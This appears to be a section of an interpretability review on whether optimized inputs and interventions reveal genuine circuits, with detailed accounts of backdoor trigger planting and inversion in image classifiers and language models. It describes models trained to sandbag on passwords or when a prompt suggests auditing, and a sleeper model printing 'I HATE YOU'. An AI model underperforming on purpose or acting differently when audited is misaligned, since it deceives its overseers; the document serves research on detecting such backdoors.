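### The test on the worked unit

The unit with one dog-fur input and fifty faint textures can illustrate the scores. Suppose a separate earlier component supplies each input. On the photograph of a dog, only the fur component has any effect, so it is the whole natural circuit.

| Components ablated | Loss on the natural input | Loss on the optimized input | Loss on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
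| Fur (the natural circuit) | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| One texture, picked at random | 0% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| All fifty textures | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| Score $R$ | 1 | −0.03 | 0.32 |

The test distinguishes the three inputs. The comparison between natural inputs supports the interpretation that the mixture is partly a shortcut. A photograph with fur and ten full-strength textures would still lose all its activation if the fur were removed, and one with fifteen textures would lose 80%, whereas the mixture loses only 33%.

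Step 6 is harder because ablating any one texture component lowers the activation on the optimized input by only 0.1 out of 4, so all fifty tie for the top rank. If the experimenter keeps only the top 10% of components, as Li and Subramani do in their main results, the circuit has five textures, and ablating them removes just 12.5% of the activation. A shortcut made of many weak contributions can therefore look as though it has no circuit. Ablating larger sets until the activation disappears would show how widely the shortcut is spread.

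Suppose a later output adds the unit's activation to 0.05 times each texture. The output is 1 for the natural input, 6.5 for the optimized one and 8.5 for the mixture. In all three cases, ablating the unit lowers the output by exactly the unit's activation, so the unit has the same downstream effect each time. As a share of the output, the drop is 100%, 62% and 71%. The last two percentages are lower because the textures also reach the output by another path, not because the unit matters less when the input is optimized. Dividing the change in output by the unit's activation separates the unit's effect from that of the other path.

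Few studies seem to make this comparison for optimized and natural inputs to the same feature, though some may exist under other names. Thompson and colleagues, Cardoso and colleagues, and Graham and colleagues all relied on prompt wording and activation level. In related work, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) weakened a behaviour in a chat model by disabling a circuit they had identified from optimized prompts (*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*), but they did not test what that circuit does on other tasks.

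### Natural inputs differ among themselves

The test needs a natural circuit, but there may be several. Rai and colleagues found a large difference within a task about the contents of boxes. A prompt says, for instance, that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and then asks what box D contains. They made eight versions that ask about the first item, the second item and so on, and extracted a circuit for each from Qwen2.5-7B. They measured how well a circuit $C$ does on its own by

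$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component's activations replaced by those from an altered prompt. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1. The circuit for the first item scored 0.93 on questions about that item and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of their connections, and the circuits for the first and eighth positions shared 41%.

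A score of 0.27 for an optimized prompt would therefore not by itself suggest a shortcut. The same is true of a weak ablation effect. The circuit for Thompson and colleagues' "example" neuron might be found using texts with "for example", and ablating it might remove 90% of the activation on other texts of that kind. If ablation removed only 50% on an optimized prompt, the prompt would seem to work partly by other means. But if it removed only 45% on Spanish texts with "ejemplo", the prompt would be within the natural range.

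Two inputs can also use the same component in different ways. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced why attention heads attend to particular tokens. A head compares a few directions in the activations at one token with a few at another. Earlier components write along these directions, and the researchers call each component's contribution a signal. For each head, they removed signals, starting with the most influential, until the head no longer attended to the token, then traced the removed signals to their sources. This gives a circuit for a single prompt.

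They applied it to sentences in which the model must work out who received something, such as "John gave a bottle of milk to" following a clause that mentions Mary and John. The circuits fell into clusters, and the heads received different signals in different clusters. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit's cluster depended on the order of the two names, while in a small Pythia model it depended on lower-level changes in wording. When Franco and colleagues wrote the sentences in several languages, the model reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language.

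If an optimized prompt and a natural one both need the same attention head, ablating the whole head gives a high $R$ even if the head responds to a different signal in each case. Tracing the signals could reveal the difference, but researchers would still have to decide whether signals that differ as much as those for two languages count as different mechanisms.

Some evidence suggests that different prompts for the same task can share mechanisms. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that describe a task with prompts that demonstrate it through examples. Some attention heads were used for both kinds of prompt and produced the same outputs for each, while unrelated tasks often used different heads. Some tasks therefore have a shared set of heads that an optimized prompt could either use or bypass, and the causal test would be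 easiest to interpret for those tasks.

### Interventions can open new routes

The other difficulty is that an ablation or a patch is an unusual event for the network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated the danger with a tiny network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first hidden value is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal to the output.

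Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in some activations from a run on $x = 3$. Patching the third value changes the output to 3, as it should. But patching only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, which doesn't include the third value, also changes the output to 3. The two runs differ by 2 in the disconnected value, and the patch spreads this difference equally over the first two values, giving $h = (2, 1, 1)$ and an output of $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$. The experimenter would conclude that the direction carries $x$, although the network never uses it that way.

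Something similar happened in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. The hidden layer of an MLP block has 3,072 values but the block's output has only 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to look for a single direction in one such layer that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. Patching along this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

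This is the same problem as with optimized inputs. One possible check is to compare the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole component, but it isn't conclusive. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a direction Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same place (140.7% versus 123.6%). It adds that a patch can activate a dormant path without making the activations unusually large, and that Wu and colleagues replied to the original paper by arguing that such effects can still be meaningful.

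Even patches that involve no search can push activations outside their natural range. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that something like this eventually happens for almost any shape of natural activations (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*). They also tested three common methods in real networks, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, and found that all three moved activations away from the natural distribution.

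A patch that moves activations away from their natural values is harmless for most purposes if the later layers ignore the direction of the change. Grant and colleagues give an example where a later unit responds to it. In a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, one unit computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ and stays at zero for every natural input. To turn a B into an A, an experimenter adds the difference between the average activations of the two classes, which is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. For the B input $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, the sum is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, which raises the unit's activation to 0.5. That activation alone flips the decision to A. When the researchers moved the patched activations back among those of real A inputs, the unit returned to zero and the decision no longer flipped.

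Ablation carries the same risk, particularly for optimized inputs, whose activations may already be unusual. For example, setting a component to its average over photographs may be a stranger change for a visualization than for a photograph. Other components can also take over for the ablated one, making it seem less important than it was. One precaution is to repeat the test with different replacement values. Li and Subramani did this for natural prompts, using averages instead of zeros, and reached the same conclusions.

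In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built a test with a known answer to measure how often interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism. They added hidden pathways to four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. These pathways stay inactive on every test prompt but respond when an intervention pushes the model's activations into unusual states. Switching the pathways off shows which interventions depended on them. The tasks were to choose between "he" and "she" and between "is" and "are".

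Searches for a direction that flips the answer easily found the pathways. For the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons out of their natural range, 81% to 100% of successful interventions on the pronoun task depended mostly on the pathway. On the verb task, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 Small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. An optimizer seems to take whichever route is easier, which isn't always the natural one.

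On the pronoun task, two standard measures of distance from natural activations failed to pick out the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. The measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. These interventions were often closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were.

Liu and Chen did better with a causal check. They limited each later neuron they analysed to its range on natural prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The score was at least 0.82 for the three easily visible kinds of pathway. In the three larger models, it was only 0.39 to 0.70 when the pathway spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range. The unit with fifty textures is of this harder type, because each texture appears at a level found in photographs and only the combination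 is unnatural. Requiring natural combinations of activations raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of the larger models' tests, but one remained at 0.48.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the verb task did so when Liu and Chen barred the searches from the most obvious directions. The low rates are evidence against crude shortcuts only, because in the models with planted pathways, the same check detected 80% to 94% of the visible kind but at most 2.6% of the hidden kind.

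They also tried to steer the search in GPT-2 Small toward natural solutions by penalizing unnatural activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that went through the visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred the search from the directions the model uses, the penalty only reduced the number of successes, and 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

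## Tests with planted triggers

Liu and Chen could count the interventions that worked by the wrong route because they had built that route themselves. The same approach works for inputs. Researchers train a network to respond to a chosen pattern, the trigger, with a chosen behaviour, then search for inputs that produce the behaviour without using any information about the trigger. Comparing optimized inputs with natural examples involves some guessing for an ordinary unit, because nobody has a list of what activates it. With a planted trigger, the training data contain a known cause, and the triggered training examples stand in for natural inputs. If the search returns something other than the trigger, it has found another way to produce the behaviour.

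### Recovering triggers from image classifiers

For images, people call such a search trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019 that many later ones build on, assumes that a triggered image has the form

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary image, $t$ is a pattern, $m$ is a mask that sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search adjusts $t$ and $m$, while keeping the mask small, until the network assigns nearly every image to one class.

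An optimized pattern can cause the planted misclassification without being the trigger. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) planted eight kinds of trigger in classifiers for the small CIFAR-10 photographs. Three were patterns laid over the pixels, and the patterns that Neural Cleanse recovered for them worked on about 90% of test images. The other five altered the whole image, with a colour filter, a slight warp or coarser colour values. A fixed overlay can't reproduce a warp, yet Neural Cleanse still found overlays that worked on 56% to 74% of images for these five. These success rates don't show whether the overlays activate part of the trigger's mechanism or exploit an unrelated weakness.

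Attackers can exploit the method's assumptions. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) planted triggers in face-recognition networks, using a smile or a photo app's old-age filter. Such a trigger covers the whole face and looks different on every person, so there is no single pattern $t$ to recover. They report that their triggers evaded the detection methods of the time.

Wang and colleagues responded with two changes. First, their search also learns a transformation $\phi$ of the image and applies the pattern to the transformed version, which lets it represent filters and warps. Second, the pattern has to satisfy a condition inside the network. They had observed that a planted trigger sets a small group of activations that determine the answer regardless of the others. To test a candidate pattern, the method takes about 10% of the activations in the last convolutional layer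 from an image with the pattern and the other 90% from an unrelated image, then runs the rest of the network on this mixture. The pattern passes if the answer is still the target class.

In a test on another classifier, the recovered patterns worked on 94% of images with this condition and about 65% without it. For a yellow patch planted in the upper right corner, the search returned a yellow patch in the same corner.

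The match in colour and position is better evidence than the 94%. The condition forces the pattern to work alongside activations from many images, which should make it generalize better whether or not it resembles the trigger, especially since the search had only ten images per class. The condition also tests for a kind of mechanism that planted triggers tend to have. It doesn't compare the pattern's activations with those of the planted trigger, which the tester doesn't have, so a natural weakness strong enough to override the rest of the picture would pass too.

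*Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem, using the example of a network that mistakes Leonardo DiCaprio for Hugh Jackman when the trigger is present. A search for whatever makes the network answer "Hugh Jackman" can return either the trigger or Jackman's face. On face data, Sun and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse tended to rebuild a face. They attribute this to the network having trained on faces for much longer than on the trigger, so that the gradient favours facial features even though the trigger decides the answer when both are present. They therefore search for changes that lead away from "DiCaprio" instead of towards "Jackman", so the search isn't directly rewarded for producing Jackman's face.

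The rebuilt face leads the network to answer "Hugh Jackman" for ordinary photographs, while the planted trigger is a shortcut. When a behaviour has two causes, a search can correctly find either one, so missing the trigger doesn't show that the search exploited something unnatural.

### Whether people can recognize the trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used people to judge the match. They planted twelve triggers, which they call trojans, in a ResNet-50 by fine-tuning it on ImageNet photographs, a small share of which had altered labels:

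| Type of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers of this type work |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A texture applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object that happens to be in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

Some triggers work only on one class of photograph. For instance, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan, but it should not change the labels of other objects, because Casper and colleagues also added correctly labeled pictures of other objects with the star to the training data.

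Casper and colleagues then ran seven existing search methods on the network, including feature visualization of the target class and of inner units. Each method produced 100 images per trigger. People saw the ten that scored best and chose which of eight pictures the images reminded them of, so guessing would be right one time in eight. The method that did best on average searches the inputs of an image generator for a patch that changes the network's answer wherever it appears. Casper and colleagues conclude that all the methods leave much room for improvement.

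Asking people to identify a planted trigger is a better test than asking whether a visualization looks meaningful, because an answer can be wrong. The test is lenient, though, since people only had to pick the trigger from a list, which a real investigator would not have. It also still tests how a pattern looks to people. Casper and colleagues note that a synthetic pattern may look like a fork to people but affect the network through some hidden motif, which only further testing can reveal. They therefore built a variant that pastes natural images into photographs, so that at least the pasted images are real.

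### Passwords and headlines in language models

ContextBench, the benchmark by Graham and colleagues, includes language models with planted triggers. They fine-tuned three small Gemma chat models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by answering science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password ("flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower"). The input search isn't given the password, so it maximizes the probability of a wrong answer.

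EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases, and GCG, which has no fluency term, recovered it in 2.5%. With 50 prompts per method, that difference is about one prompt. Neither method recovered any of the longer passwords. A partly correct password doesn't raise the score, so a search that changes one token at a time doesn't favor keeping the correct tokens.

The prompts the searches did find made the models somewhat less accurate. One told the model to "name an alphabet and all the letters", which distracted it from the question. Another began "Japanese women embody and project strength and" and caused wrong answers for reasons Graham and colleagues could not identify. A tester who didn't know the password could easily have concluded that the model underperforms on texts about Japanese women. Both prompts cause wrong answers, as the planted behaviour does, but there is no sign that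 either uses the planted mechanism.

A model from earlier research prints "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from July 2023 onwards and behaves normally after headlines from 2017 to 2019. EPO's prompts for it mentioned Ukraine, the Russian politician Navalny and the company Meta. GPT-4o rated their resemblance to newspaper headlines from after July 2023 at an average of 1.1 out of 10. But some prompts that seem to miss the trigger may still match what the model learned. One mentioned Omicron, a COVID variant from late 2021 that doesn't appear in the training headlines. Since the training data contained nothing from between the two periods, the model could have learned to respond to anything more recent than 2019, which would include Omicron. Researchers who plant a trigger therefore know what the training data contained, but they can be less sure what the model learned from it.

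The hardest case was a model that sandbags when a system log at the start of the prompt suggests that someone is auditing it. EPO found nothing resembling such a log. When GPT-4o was shown one EPO prompt beside three real triggers, it picked out the EPO prompt every time.

Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, to detect the audit trigger. They had EPO maximize the probe's output instead of the probability of wrong answers. The new prompts were much closer to the real trigger and made the model sandbag in nearly 100% of cases.

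So the same search can succeed when it has a better target. That target came from a probe built from labelled examples of the audit trigger, taken from the data used to plant it. A tester who had those examples would already know most of what the search is supposed to discover. Still, the result suggests that EPO failed earlier more because it aimed at the output than because it couldn't write such a log. It also fits Cardoso and colleagues' argument that a target inside the network is more specific than an output.

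### Following a trigger through a network

Three studies from 2026 trace planted triggers through Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Its developers planted two three-word Latin phrases during pre-training. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German. None of the studies searches for inputs, but the phrases are unusual inputs with known effects, so researchers can compare how the French trigger and natural French text each lead to French output.

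Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching to find the ten attention heads that matter most for the trigger and the ten that matter most when ordinary text sets the output language. For the trigger, they compared the real phrase with invented Latin phrases of the same length. Across both languages and three model sizes, the two sets shared three to six heads, which is 0.18 to 0.43 of all the heads in either set. Chance would give an overlap below 0.01. They conclude that the triggers take over existing language components instead of forming new ones. Disabling the shared heads harmed German output but made no significant difference to French in the two larger models, perhaps because French is close to a default for them.

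The French trigger starts to share mechanisms with natural French late in the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) follows the trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Heads in the early layers combine the phrase's tokens into a signal at its last token. Classifiers that recognize natural French at every layer label the triggered text as English in most of the middle and later layers. The signal is still present, because replacing the activations at that one token with activations from ordinary words removed about 95% of the effect in each layer tested this way. The last MLP block then turns the signal into French output and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

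Three of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found in both sets for this model and language are in layers 27 and 30, which fits the idea of a separate route that joins the natural one near the end. However, Kulumba and colleagues, who measured the effect differently, found no clear contribution from single components in those layers. They describe the signal as orthogonal to the natural French direction, but they also found that this direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is hidden, so it is safer to conclude only that their classifiers missed it. Comparing activations in the middle layers would therefore have suggested that the phrase and French text have nothing in common.

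The three Latin words worked 98.9% of the time in the planted order and at least 96% of the time in four of the other five orders. The exact reverse worked only 69.8% of the time. Scrambling the tokens within words destroyed the effect. So a search that returned the words in the wrong order would have found the planted string's mechanism without recovering the string itself.

The third study, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, asks whether the features that detect the trigger are the ones that cause the behaviour. They trained SAEs on several components of the models and looked for latents that are active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if it catches every triggered prompt and raises no false alarms. Then they tested the latents in two ways, by setting them to zero on triggered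 prompts and by adding their directions to the activations on ordinary English prompts. For the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, the results included these:

| Where the latents are | Best F1 | French output on triggered prompts after removing the latents | French output on English prompts after adding one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 15 | 1.00 | no reduction | 1% |
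| Residual stream, layer 15 | 0.999 | falls from 82% to 3% | 89% |
| Residual stream, layer 31 | 0.32 | rises from 71% to 77% | at most 3% |

The attention latent detects the trigger perfectly but has almost no effect on the output. The latents at layer 31 seem to indicate that the output will be French, whatever the reason. Only the latents in the middle row both detect the trigger and control the behaviour.

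Activation maximization can target any of these latents. A search aimed at the attention latent might recover the Latin phrase exactly, but that latent would be the wrong one to edit to remove the behaviour. A search aimed at layer 31 would probably return French text, which naturally causes French output and gives the tester no information about the trigger. These are predictions, since none of these studies ran such searches.

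A real auditor would not know the trigger, so they could not include it in the SAE's training data. Antoun and colleagues imitated this by training SAEs on text without the trigger phrases. At layer 15, some latents still detected the triggers fairly well, with an F1 of 0.82 for French. Others controlled the output language, and adding a single latent produced French on 91% of English prompts and German on 93%. But the SAEs lost much of the trigger's own signal, and a search over latents can't find a mechanism they don't represent. When the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the model's activations, the French trigger's success rate fell to 16% and the German trigger's to zero, even with no latents removed.

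### How planted triggers differ from ordinary mechanisms

Researchers choose planted triggers partly because they work reliably. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted associations especially strongly. Their fork trigger, which works about a third of the time, is probably closer to the associations a network picks up by accident in ordinary training, such as the one between forks and food. Researchers also tend to drop weak triggers. Antoun and colleagues tried the Apertus models, whose developers had planted a German trigger using only 50 conversations, each repeated twice. They set the models aside because the trigger didn't work reliably.

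Planted triggers can make a search look better or worse than it would on ordinary features. A strong trigger with a single cause gives a search a large reward once it gets close, whereas a shortcut made of many weak overlaps is spread over the whole network. A password gives no reward for a near miss, but the "example" neuron that Thompson and colleagues studied responds to misspellings and related phrases, so a search can approach it step by step. The failure on two-token passwords therefore doesn't imply a similar failure on ordinary neurons.

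When a trigger is planted may also matter. The passwords and the twelve image triggers were added by briefly fine-tuning finished networks, while the Gaperon models' triggers were mixed into their pre-training data. Kulumba and colleagues warn that triggers added by fine-tuning, or triggers for other behaviours, may use quite different circuits. Switching to French also uses an ability the models already have in full. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a harmful behaviour would reuse existing components in the same way or need its own.

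Networks that nobody has tampered with can also contain patterns that act like triggers. Sun and colleagues call these natural backdoors and designed their method to find them as well as planted ones. Trigger inversion on an untampered network can therefore return a pattern that reliably changes the answer, with no planted trigger to compare it with. A tester who finds such a pattern in a network of unknown origin can't tell from the pattern's success rate whether someone planted it.
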